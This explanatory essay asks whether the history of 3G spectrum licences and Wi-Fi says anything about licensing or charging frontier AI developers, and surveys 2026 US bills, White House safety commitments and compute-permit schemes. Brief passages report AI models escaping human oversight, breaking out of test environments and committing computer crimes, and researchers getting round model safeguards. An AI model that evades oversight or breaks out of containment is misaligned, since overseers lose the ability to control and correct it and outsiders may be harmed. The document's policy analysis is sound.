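# What the 3G spectrum auctions and unlicensed Wi-Fi teach about licensing AI

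## Spectrum licences, unlicensed bands and AI licences

In 2000 and 2001 European mobile operators paid governments more than $100 billion for licences to run third-generation (3G) networks, the first designed for mobile data. The operators took on heavy debts and launched late. Over the same years Wi-Fi, a way of connecting computers by short-range radio, spread through homes, offices and cafés on frequencies that anyone could use without a licence. Some people argue from this that if governments make the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models hold a licence or pay a fee, the work will move into channels that governments barely oversee.

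The warning may be right, but it relies on the word "licence", which has a fairly settled meaning in radio and several competing ones in AI policy.

### Why states license transmitters

The radio spectrum is the range of frequencies on which radio waves can carry information. Engineers measure frequency in hertz, or cycles per second. Mobile phones and Wi-Fi mostly use frequencies between several hundred megahertz (MHz, millions of hertz) and several gigahertz (GHz, billions of hertz). Higher frequencies have room for more data but do not travel as far, so an operator that uses them has to build more masts to cover the same country.

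Interference is a receiver's failure to pick out the signal it is tuned for when nearby transmitters use the same or neighbouring frequencies. *Open Spectrum* (Werbach, 2002) compares radio waves to the ripples from two stones in a pond, which pass through each other and carry on. Interference arises in the receiver, so one television may show a sharp picture while another beside it shows a fuzzy one, because the first has a better tuner. Werbach, a former counsel at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian radio in the United States, concluded that smarter receivers would make much exclusive licensing unnecessary. Regulators had mostly assumed that receivers were crude and that the state therefore had to keep transmitters apart.

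The economic case for licensing spectrum starts from the problem of interference. Myers (2023), in *Spectrum Auctions*, likens unregulated spectrum to a fishery, where each boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the others and nobody can keep a boat out. Similarly, the owner of a transmitter gains from a stronger signal but isn't harmed when it ruins a neighbour's reception. A licence gives its holder the right to keep others off the frequency.

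In principle the state could stop there and let people trade. The economist Ronald Coase developed this argument from the case of radio in 1959, and Myers illustrates it with a mobile operator whose signals disturb an airport's radar. Suppose the disturbance costs the airport 80 and avoiding it would cost the operator 100. If the airport owns the right to a quiet frequency, the operator buys that right for between 80 and 100. If the operator owns the right to transmit, the airport can offer at most 80 to stop it, and the operator refuses. The operator transmits either way. But this result requires cheap and easy bargaining, and Myers, who spent 25 years at the British regulator Ofcom, describes the market in mobile licences as thin, with real transaction costs and strategic motives. The first owner of a licence may well keep it even when someone else would make better use of it, so the method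 of handing out licences matters a good deal.

### What a 3G licence gave its holder

Britain awarded five 3G licences in April 2000. Each gave its holder exclusive nationwide use of a block of frequencies near 2.1 GHz. According to the National Audit Office's *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001), the main blocks came in pairs, one carrying signals to handsets and the other carrying signals back. Two licences had 15 MHz in each direction and three had 10 MHz. The licences lasted about twenty years and required each holder to build a network that reached 80% of the population by the end of 2007. A company could not transfer its licence or hold more than one.

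Other countries set different terms. The European Commission's *The Introduction of Third Generation Mobile Communications in the European Union* (2001) lists between four and six licences per country, most lasting 15 or 20 years. Germany required coverage of 25% of its population by the end of 2003 and 50% by the end of 2005. Finland set no coverage figure. According to the National Audit Office, Sweden required 100% coverage.

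Spectrum licences are exclusive and long-term because networks are expensive to build. Operators cannot recover what they spend on masts and switching equipment, so they will hesitate to invest if a newcomer can drown out their signal or if their right to transmit may lapse in three years. Truth on the Market's *The AI Boom Still Runs on Old-Fashioned Airwaves* (2026) still defends exclusive licences on this ground. In exchange, operators accepted the coverage duty, in addition to any payment, and governments did not readily renegotiate the terms. In April 2001, with the telecoms industry in trouble, a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers would lengthen the British licences or relax the timetable for building the networks. The minister refused in a written answer (Hansard, 2001), saying that companies had known the conditions when they decided whether to bid and how much.

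### Beauty contests and auctions

A government with more applicants than licences has two main ways to choose among them. In a beauty contest, officials publish criteria and pick the proposals they judge best. The National Audit Office saw two weaknesses in this method. Applicants have an incentive to exaggerate how many customers they will attract, and officials struggle to tell when they do. Losing applicants also suspect officials of favouring national firms, and some go to court.

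In an auction, bidders offer money instead of promises. In an ascending auction, the price rises until no bidder will go higher, so the runner-up's valuation sets what the winner pays. Prat and Valletti (2000), in *Spectrum Auctions Versus Beauty Contests*, give the simplest case, in which one bidder values a licence at 3 and another at 2. The second bidder drops out when the price reaches 2, and the first wins the licence for about that amount, although it would have paid 3.

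Governments selling several licences at once usually run a simultaneous ascending auction. In each round, companies may raise the bid on any licence they are eligible for, and the auctioneer announces the leading bidder for each one. Activity rules disqualify companies that wait instead of bidding. The auction ends when a round brings no new bids. Britain's 3G auction took 150 rounds over 52 days, with 13 companies competing for five licences.

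The theory's weakness is that it assumes bidders know what a licence is worth to them. Nobody in 2000 knew what 3G would earn. When all bidders are guessing at the same uncertain revenue, the winner is likely to be the one who guessed too high, a hazard economists call the winner's curse. A pure auction also doesn't test whether the winner can run a network. Britain admitted any company that lodged a £50 million deposit, and officials never asked for detailed business plans.

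Whether to require a licence, how to choose the holder and how much to charge are separate decisions, and a government can combine them in almost any way. Finland, Sweden and France all awarded licences through beauty contests, which compare applicants' proposals. Finland and Sweden charged next to nothing, while France set a price of €9.8 billion for two licences.

### What an unlicensed band allows and withholds

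On some frequencies, anyone may transmit if their equipment meets technical rules. The state checks the device rather than the user. *No Permission Needed* (Rankin, 2024) notes that in the United States the FCC approves wireless transmission equipment, including Wi-Fi. The most important rule limits power, because a weak signal fades before it reaches many neighbours. The manufacturer bears the burden of getting the equipment authorised, while the household that buys it fills in no form and pays nothing for the frequency.

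The household's use of the spectrum is not protected. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General conditions of operation* (1989), registering or certifying a device does not give anyone a right to keep using a given frequency. The user must not cause harmful interference and must accept interference from licensed stations, other people's unlicensed devices, and industrial, scientific and medical equipment. If an FCC representative notifies the user that a device is causing harmful interference, the user must switch it off until the problem is fixed.

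This is a poor basis for a national telephone network but works well for a link across a room. According to Werbach, the most popular unlicensed band, at 2.4 GHz, was so full of microwave ovens, cordless phones and baby monitors that it was nicknamed the "junk band". Wi-Fi, a family of standards for local networks that engineers label IEEE 802.11, took off in that band. A small base station, usually with a wired connection to the internet, serves devices within a few hundred feet. Werbach put sales in 2002 at well over a billion dollars a year, in a market that had not existed three years earlier. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, the think tank that published Rankin's study, now counts more than 18 billion Wi-Fi devices in operation.

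Unlicensed bands are still regulated, and bad technical rules can limit their use. The FCC long applied different requirements to three portions of the 5 GHz band, which made it hard to build a device that could use them all. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Triumph of Wi-Fi* (2023) records that the FCC simplified these requirements only in 2014. Some schemes fall between licensed and unlicensed. In 2006 Britain auctioned licences for a narrow band next to the main mobile frequencies that gave every winner an equal right to use the whole band and left the holders to coordinate among themselves. The regulator later judged the risk of interference low enough to drop the licences and let anyone use the band.

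### What an AI licence could mean

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model with large amounts of data and computing power. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. The term is relative, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. Many developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access, which lets them refuse a customer, watch for abuse or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A frontier model can also be open-weight. A developer may also train a model without telling anyone.

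Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, has called for a new agency to license AI. The best-known objection from the radio world comes from Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017. His essay for Brookings, a Washington research institute, *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Wheeler, 2024), calls the idea impractical and anti-competitive. Wheeler points out that a licence grants privileges as well as imposing duties, and the privilege of shutting out competitors is no doubt attractive to companies that ask for a licence. In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) counted more than 300 AI bills in the US Congress alone.

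Discussions of "licensing AI" tend to conflate four different rules. Suppose a company trains a model, uses it privately for a year and then sells access to the public.

A permission to train would bind this company before the model existed. The regulator would have to learn of the training run in advance, and could stop a model that the company never meant to sell. A permission to release would not bind the company during the first year, but only when it opened the model to customers or published the weights. Much of the concern about undisclosed internal use is about this period before release.

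A company charged a one-off fee of, say, $1 billion owes the same sum whether it finds ten customers or ten million, and once it has paid, the money is a sunk cost. The fee may keep a small rival out or strain the company's finances, but unlike a usage fee, it adds nothing to the cost of serving one more customer. With a usage fee of one cent per request, a company that handles a million requests owes $10,000 and one that handles a trillion owes $10 billion. The usage fee also gives every customer a small reason to look for a service that does not pay it. A government could also charge for computing instead of requests, or issue compute permits, which are tradable rights to use a stated amount of computing for AI.

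The auctioned 3G licence combined a permission with a very large one-off fee. The history of 3G is therefore most relevant to AI rules that combine the two. It is much less relevant to a free permission with safety conditions, or to a charge that starts near zero and grows with use.

### The comparison as a chain of four claims

Spelled out, the warning from 3G makes four claims:

1. Licence fees loaded mobile operators with debt.
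2. The debt delayed 3G.
3. Cost and delay moved use to Wi-Fi.
4. AI licences would have a similar effect.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Operators that borrowed to pay for licences may have borrowed at the same time to buy other companies. A network can be late because its owner is short of cash or because nobody has yet made a handset that works, and the launch date alone does not show which. The claim about Wi-Fi is harder to support, because it requires evidence that people used Wi-Fi for things they would otherwise have done over 3G, not just that Wi-Fi grew while 3G stalled. Werbach thought in 2002 that short-range unlicensed links could handle many of the data services that operators had planned for 3G. Westling (2026), in *The Invisible Infrastructure*, instead describes a division of labour, with licensed spectrum for wide-area networks and unlicensed spectrum for much indoor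 use. If the same division held in 2002, Wi-Fi could have grown without taking much use from 3G.

The analogy between spectrum and AI can fail even if all the preceding claims about spectrum are true. Licences might still push AI into less governed channels for reasons unrelated to telephones, in which case the conclusion would be right but 3G would be the wrong evidence for it.

People who accept the warning believe that licences and fees for frontier AI would push development and use towards open-weight models, foreign services and undisclosed internal use. Supporters of licensing or charging believe that the effects of frontier models are large enough for the state to decide who may build or release them, or to make developers pay. A third group, including Wheeler, would instead have a dedicated regulator enforce technical and behavioural standards on everyone who offers AI, without requiring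 a licence.

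## The case that licences and fees push activity elsewhere

Rankin's *No Permission Needed*, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute published on 19 November 2024, makes the Wi-Fi part of this warning at length and credits Wi-Fi's success to free entry. Rankin is a lawyer with more than thirty years' work for cable, telecommunications and technology companies, and the institute describes its mission as removing "government-created barriers to economic freedom".

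### Rankin's history of Wi-Fi

In 1985 the FCC opened a few bands that seemed to have little value to unlicensed use. Its rules focused on preventing interference and let manufacturers decide what to build. The first wireless routers appeared in 1988. Later a common standard let one company's laptop work with another's base station, and Apple released the first mass-market products, the iBook laptop and the AirPort base station. Greg Ennis, who co-wrote the technical proposal behind the standard, compares what followed to the Wild West. Consumers set up thousands of overlapping networks with equipment from hundreds of manufacturers, without needing approval from any operator.

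Rankin calls this "permissionless innovation", a term he takes from the policy analyst Adam Thierer. The state allows new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and deals with problems as they arise. Rankin contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first show that their inventions will not cause harm. He argues that the FCC in 1985 could not have foreseen tablets or coffee-shop hotspots, so demanding proof of safety or usefulness would have meant asking about products nobody had yet imagined.

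Rankin's figures come largely from interested parties. The trade association for American cable companies supplied the estimate that Wi-Fi delivers 53% of US internet traffic, and a Wi-Fi advocacy group sponsored the study that valued Wi-Fi's contribution to the American economy at $995 billion in 2021. Cable companies sell mobile service over other firms' networks and move more than 80% of the data onto Wi-Fi, so they gain directly from unlicensed spectrum. Wi-Fi is plainly in very wide use, but that does not explain why it grew. Rankin contrasts this with China, where the state censors the internet and promotes its own wireless standard, but he also reports that Chinese stations, cafés and shops offer Wi-Fi. Censorship and a rival standard may well hold back innovation, but the comparison with China does not show that spectrum licences or fees do.

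The study's main text mentions AI policy only once, in a remark that many American states are passing or considering AI laws. Rankin drew the lesson for AI in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's news release, *Wi-Fi success shows permissionless innovation is a competitive advantage*, where he urged policymakers to "remember the importance of permissionless innovation" when they consider AI. He does not discuss the 3G auctions. In his account, people choose Wi-Fi because it is cheap and open, and nothing drives them out of the licensed bands. The institute does not object to those bands either. Another of its posts, *Wi-Fi*, attributes all of Wi-Fi's success to openness and then asks Congress to renew the FCC's power to hold auctions.

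### How a licence could move AI work

Critics of AI licensing have described most of a mechanism by which licences could push activity elsewhere, starting with the burden of applying for one. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, responds to a white paper that proposed licensing among other measures. He objects that a newcomer would need permission before it could even try to match the best existing model. The newcomer would have to pay to apply and then wait, while companies that already held a licence carried on.

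Large companies bear such costs more easily. A compliance bill of $10 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but it could use up all the money a startup has raised. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, argues that established companies want the rules. Fortune (2023) reported a talk in which Gurley quoted the economist George Stigler's view that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and applied it to AI. Gurley's evidence included Tropos Networks, a company backed by Benchmark whose equipment let cities offer free Wi-Fi across their downtowns. Hundreds of mayors were interested. Gurley said that when Philadelphia took it up, Verizon and Comcast sent lobbyists to the Pennsylvania legislature to push bills that would protect them.

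The Tropos story supports Gurley's point about incumbents, but it complicates the wider argument. Tropos already used unlicensed spectrum, and its larger rivals went to the legislature anyway. Incumbents with enough influence to shape a licence may also have enough to block the unlicensed alternatives. Gurley closed by saying that Silicon Valley owes its success to its distance from Washington. In *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, Blank (2023) considered this poor advice for a startup entering a regulated market.

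Some entrants might neither pay nor leave. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* points out that if a licence applies only above a certain size, a promising startup has a reason to stay below that size. That would be a real drawback of licensing, but the startup would be growing more slowly rather than moving elsewhere.

Other developers and users would look for options that need no permission, and Howard lists several. A company or government could train its own model. He put the cost at roughly $100 million in 2023, when even the smallest firm on a list of the world's 2,000 largest had revenue of $7 billion. He notes that a company could not offer such a model to the public without breaking the proposed rules, but its staff would still have full use of it. Thieves could use bribery or blackmail to copy the weights of an existing model.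 Volunteers could pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers, as they have already done for scientific projects such as Folding@Home.

Falling costs make these routes easier to take. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, notes that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They put the cost of training Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, at under $1 million. Its developers used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $800,000 at the lowest rental price the essay gives ($1.44 an hour) and about $2.3 million at the highest ($4.10). Many organisations could afford either sum. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a licence for models of a given capability would help for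 a few years at most, after which so many people could afford to train one that no regulator could police them all.

That calculation applies to a fixed level of capability. If the frontier keeps moving and each new frontier model costs more than the last, a licence that applies only to the frontier might still cover few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that such a threshold is perhaps more feasible, but say enforcing it would take extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer complied voluntarily.

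They also argue that licensing would concentrate the market, which seems to conflict with the claim that nobody could enforce it, since a rule that stops no one cannot shut out competitors. Both claims can be true only if the rule binds some developers and misses others. Firms that have a reputation to protect and are easy to find would obey or give up, and the market would narrow to the largest of them, while people willing to break the law would carry on.

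In the last part of the mechanism, the open channel improves fastest. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The compound interest of innovation* compares innovation to savings, with each breakthrough becoming the basis for the next. Open AI models would improve in a similar way, since anyone who downloads one can modify it and publish the result. For the argument to work, open models only have to become good enough that users no longer think the licensed service is worth the fee or the wait, even if closed models remain better.

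### The investors' case for open models

*Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on 28 April 2026, makes a fuller argument for open models. It argues that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of open models alone. The firm has an interest in the outcome because it makes its money by investing in young companies, which spend less if they can use cheap models that anyone may modify. The paper cites research estimating that a switch from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $25 billion.

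They accept that American closed models may lead the world, but they worry about what other people build on, which they call the "default layer" of AI development. By their figures, 80% of developers who build with open tools already use Chinese ones. They attribute part of this to proposed American regulation. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, senators proposed a broad licensing regime, and California's legislature considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to guard against misuse of their models. They write that such proposals "likely cast a shadow over open source development" and led some American developers to keep their models closed.

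The proposals failed, and the governor vetoed SB 1047. Ramaswamy and Perault are therefore blaming the prospect of a licence rather than an actual one, and "likely" fits the strength of their evidence. Chinese models may also have spread because they were free, capable and easy to adapt. The essay describes DeepSeek's model as comparable with the leading ones.

The Wi-Fi comparison also does not quite predict the direction of movement. According to Ramaswamy and Perault, the threat of regulation pushed American developers from open models to closed ones, because open release looked riskier. Users went the other way, to open models from abroad. The cases differ because a state has to decide to exempt an unlicensed band, and nobody has promised open-weight models a similar exemption. If an AI licence covered both open and closed models, American developers could not lawfully avoid it by releasing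 open models, and open weights would come from developers whom American law does not reach.

Ramaswamy and Perault also warn of "bans in disguise", meaning rules that open developers cannot obey. Their example involves a different kind of licence, the open-source licence, which is a copyright permission from the developer to the user that by definition the developer cannot withdraw. A law that required developers to revoke users' permissions would therefore ban open-source models without mentioning them. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, found that some users saw an advantage in releases that cannot be withdrawn. They believed that companies were publishing weights to get ahead of the law, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once copies are in circulation.

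### Developers who leave the country

A developer could also respond to a strict licence by working elsewhere. Testifying to a House subcommittee after the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model startled American politicians, Thierer (2025) argued that freedom to innovate is America's main advantage over China. In an essay attached to the testimony, Thierer wrote that AI safety treaties would constrain Western countries while China advanced rapidly. In other testimony, Thierer told Congress that Europe had "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation".

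This worry conflates two outcomes. An American developer might move its operations to a more lenient country, or it might stay and fall behind a foreign rival that never faced the rule. Thierer's evidence is mostly of the second kind. DeepSeek, for example, is a Chinese rival, not an American company that moved abroad to escape a licence. The weakness of Europe's technology companies fits the argument, but it is also consistent with explanations unrelated to regulation.

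How much a developer gains by moving abroad depends on what the licence covers. A developer can avoid needing a licence to train a model by training it in another country. A licence to release the model can still apply after the move, because a company that wants American customers has to meet American conditions wherever it trained the model. Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act, which Ramaswamy and Perault criticise, applied to any model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A country with a small market has less leverage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as lacking both America's direct influence over AI companies and the EU's power to shape markets. A government in that position would find it harder to ignore a developer's threat to leave.

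### Welcome movement and worrying movement

People who agree that licences would move AI work elsewhere may disagree about whether that is bad. Rankin and the Andreessen Horowitz writers welcome the move. They regard the open channel as the place where innovation happens, so they think people do well to go there and the state does harm by obstructing them. The other view is that the move is dangerous because powerful models end up where nobody checks them.

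Howard thinks open models would make society safer by letting many more experts find and counter threats. He fears private access, with a few companies, governments and thieves holding full models that everyone else can reach only through a restricted service. These groups, he writes, "could become more powerful than any state". His position is consistent, but people would contradict themselves if they argued both that open models are harmless and that a licence is dangerous because it would drive people to open models.

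Which version a person holds depends largely on how dangerous they expect AI to be. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose licensing, acknowledge this in a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and on that view open models reduce the concentration of power. But they concede that if the threat is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, limiting the number of developers may be necessary and promoting open models could help unleash it.

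Wi-Fi directly illustrates only the welcome version. The FCC had approved the equipment and limited its power before it went on sale, so people who set up a wireless network did not escape inspection. Rankin calls Wi-Fi a "polite" technology because a device listens for other users before it transmits. A faulty router disrupts nearby reception until someone unplugs it. Nobody in this case acquired a dangerous capability out of the regulator's sight. Pirate radio, a comparison Wheeler has drawn, is closer to the worried version.

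Those who hold the welcome version need to show that Wi-Fi grew because of free entry, rather than, say, the common standard or the spread of home broadband, and that free entry affects AI development in the same way. They also have to weigh the harm from open models against the benefits. They do not need to show that licences drive developers elsewhere, because even if every developer stayed and paid, Rankin could still object to the inventions lost.

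The worried version of the argument depends on licences pushing activity elsewhere. Its proponents have to show that a licence would move people who would otherwise have stayed under some kind of oversight, and that the models they moved to would be capable enough to matter. They also need to specify how the activity would escape oversight, because different licences leave different gaps. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals before Congress in December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but would leave room for the company to use it internally. The draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well.

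Even a licence that drove some developers underground could leave the public safer. Suppose that 100 developers could build a dangerous model and the state checks none of them. It then introduces a licence, and 60 developers accept inspection, 30 give up and 10 break the law by carrying on in secret. The state now inspects 60 developers instead of none, so the public is worse off only if the 10 do more harm than the unchecked 100 would have done. That could happen if customers left the inspected services for theirs, or if the 10 used to share safety information voluntarily and have stopped. Someone who expected that outcome might oppose the licence, or ask for a cheaper one that fewer developers would want to avoid or a broader one that was harder to escape.

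## The case for licensing or charging developers of frontier AI

Supporters of licensing care most about having models checked before release. A court can order a company to pay for damage afterwards, but some damage is permanent and some exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of helping someone do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It has reason to release the model if it expects to earn more than that. A regulator whose approval the company needs can take the full $100 billion into account.

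Timing matters even more for open-weight models. If a company runs a model on its own machines, the threat of losing its licence gives it a lasting reason to keep to its conditions. That threat is no use once other people have downloaded the weights, so a state that wants to stop a dangerous open-weight model has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, citing models that had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed and published, asked for binding government standards and for independent testing before a developer deploys a model, whether to customers or to its own staff. It did not ask for a licence requirement. In a separate set of principles, ARI called for a defined procedure to "prohibit, restrict,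 or pause" deployment in the most serious cases, which would let developers go ahead unless the government objected.

How well licensing works depends on the regulator's judgement. If its tests miss a dangerous capability, the model is released with an official approval that may make customers less careful. A regulator that refuses too readily also does harm, for instance by holding back a model that would have sped up the search for a drug. The case for licensing assumes that wrongly refusing a model usually does less harm than wrongly approving one, because a government can reverse a refusal a few months later.

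### From a Senate hearing to draft laws

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. That September, two members of the subcommittee, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, included a licensing body in a framework for legislation.

Later designs applied controls at different points. A Senate bill in the 118th U.S. Congress (2023–2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models and certain chips and rented computing. The office could therefore have examined the inputs to training as well as the finished models. An export licence instead controls who abroad may receive a model. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic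 in June 2026 that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways round their safeguards.

OpenAI has since moved away from Altman's original proposal. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the company's June 2026 plan for a federal law, under which the government would evaluate frontier models and developers would have to cooperate, but a bad result could not block a release. Wheeler suspected that companies liked licences because they shut out competitors. That may have been true in 2023, but if OpenAI still valued that protection so highly, it would presumably have kept asking for licences.

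State legislatures had meanwhile been trying both stricter and milder rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey by the think tank CSIS of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, reports that the most demanding state bills failed and that those that became law mostly followed what companies were already doing.

### What was before Congress in December 2026

Licensing, properly defined, requires a developer to wait for government approval. Only one of the five main federal proposals clearly does this, though newspapers tend to use the term for any bill that could stop a model.

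| Proposal | Stage | Does a developer need approval before release? |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | Yes. This is a true licence to release. |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Outline in November, discussion draft in early December | Nearly. Models must pass government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them. |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | First version in July, revised in November | No. The government can stop a model it finds dangerous. |
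| S.2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Sponsors pressing for a vote in September | No. The developer must take part in an evaluation. |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Under negotiation, with no text by mid-September | No. The government could block a release. |

Senator Adam Schiff's news release, which Targeted News Service carried on 3 December, presents the MONITOR Act as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Private verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues call the bill a "full-on licensing regime" but consider the SAFE AI Act stronger, partly because it covers models that a company uses only internally.

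Two Democrats and a Republican sponsor the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". The outline included civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and it left states free to go further. The draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders.

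One clause of the draft bill applies as early as training. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them, and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret these two powers together as enough to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately.

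The July version of the FRONTIER Act creates licences for auditors rather than developers. It sorts developers by size, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report on each new model it deploys and tell the government about serious incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over the same period, must retain a government-licensed auditor who can look at its records at any time.

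If that auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the risk to the Commerce Secretary. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. After a referral, the Secretary may suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary needs fresh findings to renew it. A company that defies an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The summary lists no licence fee for developers, whose costs would come from audits and paperwork.

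In *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong described the July bill as "a visibility bill at heart" with a big stick attached. That description still fits the revised version, which sets no binding federal safety standards but, unlike the July version, would not override stronger state laws. The bill seems to have lost some support because of this change. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, had not formally joined the new bill by early December.

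Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S.2938, would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems. Developers could not deploy such a system without taking part, but they could still deploy one that got a poor result. When the senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

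Less is known about the Senate draft. Its negotiators are Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account based on aides and a lobbyist. Developers would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block some unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

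A licence and a power to block have different effects when the regulator is busy. Suppose ten models arrive in a month and the agency has staff to examine four. Under a licence, the other six wait and their developers lose sales, while under a power to block they go on sale unexamined. The burden of proof also differs, because a licence applicant has to show that its model is acceptable, whereas at a hearing under the July FRONTIER Act the Secretary has to justify the order. People who worry that licences drive developers away should find a power to block less troubling, since a developer that hears nothing from the regulator can carry on.

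### The White House's objection

President Trump's administration has opposed compulsory licensing, at least officially. According to Mills, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to work with federal agencies on security assessments, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment.

Trump's objection is mostly about cost and competition with China. In a social media post on 14 September, which Solender links to, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. He also complained that Google wanted to build a massive plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. This is a version of the warning that companies will move abroad,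 although the permits were presumably for construction rather than model safety.

The administration prefers agreements with the companies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, covering independent audits and internal controls. In December the two sides set a deadline of the end of the month for the companies to hire outside auditors, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord remains nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law.

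The administration's practice is less clear than its statements. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a remarkable shift in its attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unprecedented ability to attack computer systems. Hashim and colleagues go further, writing that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the administration already handles new models. If they are right, the United States already has something like a licence, but without a statute. Developers would then face the delay of a licence without the written criteria or rights of appeal that a law would give them.

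### Permits and taxes on computing

A government could also make developers pay. The proposals differ in what they charge for and in what the charge is meant to achieve.

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* presents the most developed safety scheme. It proposes a system for computing similar to the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. The EU capped total emissions, distributed permits and let polluters trade them. Prices crashed at first because there were too many permits, and regulators then tightened the cap.

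A regulator would first decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on how much computing they use and signs of what the model can do. It would then cap the total computing for those runs over some period and auction permits up to the cap. If one permit covered 10²⁴ operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need 100 permits.

Next, independent evaluators examine each developer's safeguards, and the regulator uses a risk multiplier to adjust the number of permits the developer needs. A careful company with a multiplier of 0.8 needs 80 permits for the run, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 needs 150. At $1 million a permit, the first pays $80 million and the second $150 million. If the careless company could bring its multiplier down to 1 by spending $30 million on security, it would save $50 million on permits. Christoph wants safety work to become a way to cut costs.

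Companies could then trade permits. If the careful developer found a way to train the same model with half the computing, it could sell 40 permits to a developer with a more valuable use for them. Random audits would catch companies that trained without permits. Suppose inspectors examine one run in ten. The careless company saves $150 million by hiding its run, so the penalty must exceed $1.5 billion to make compliance cheaper. Christoph therefore wants penalties that escalate.

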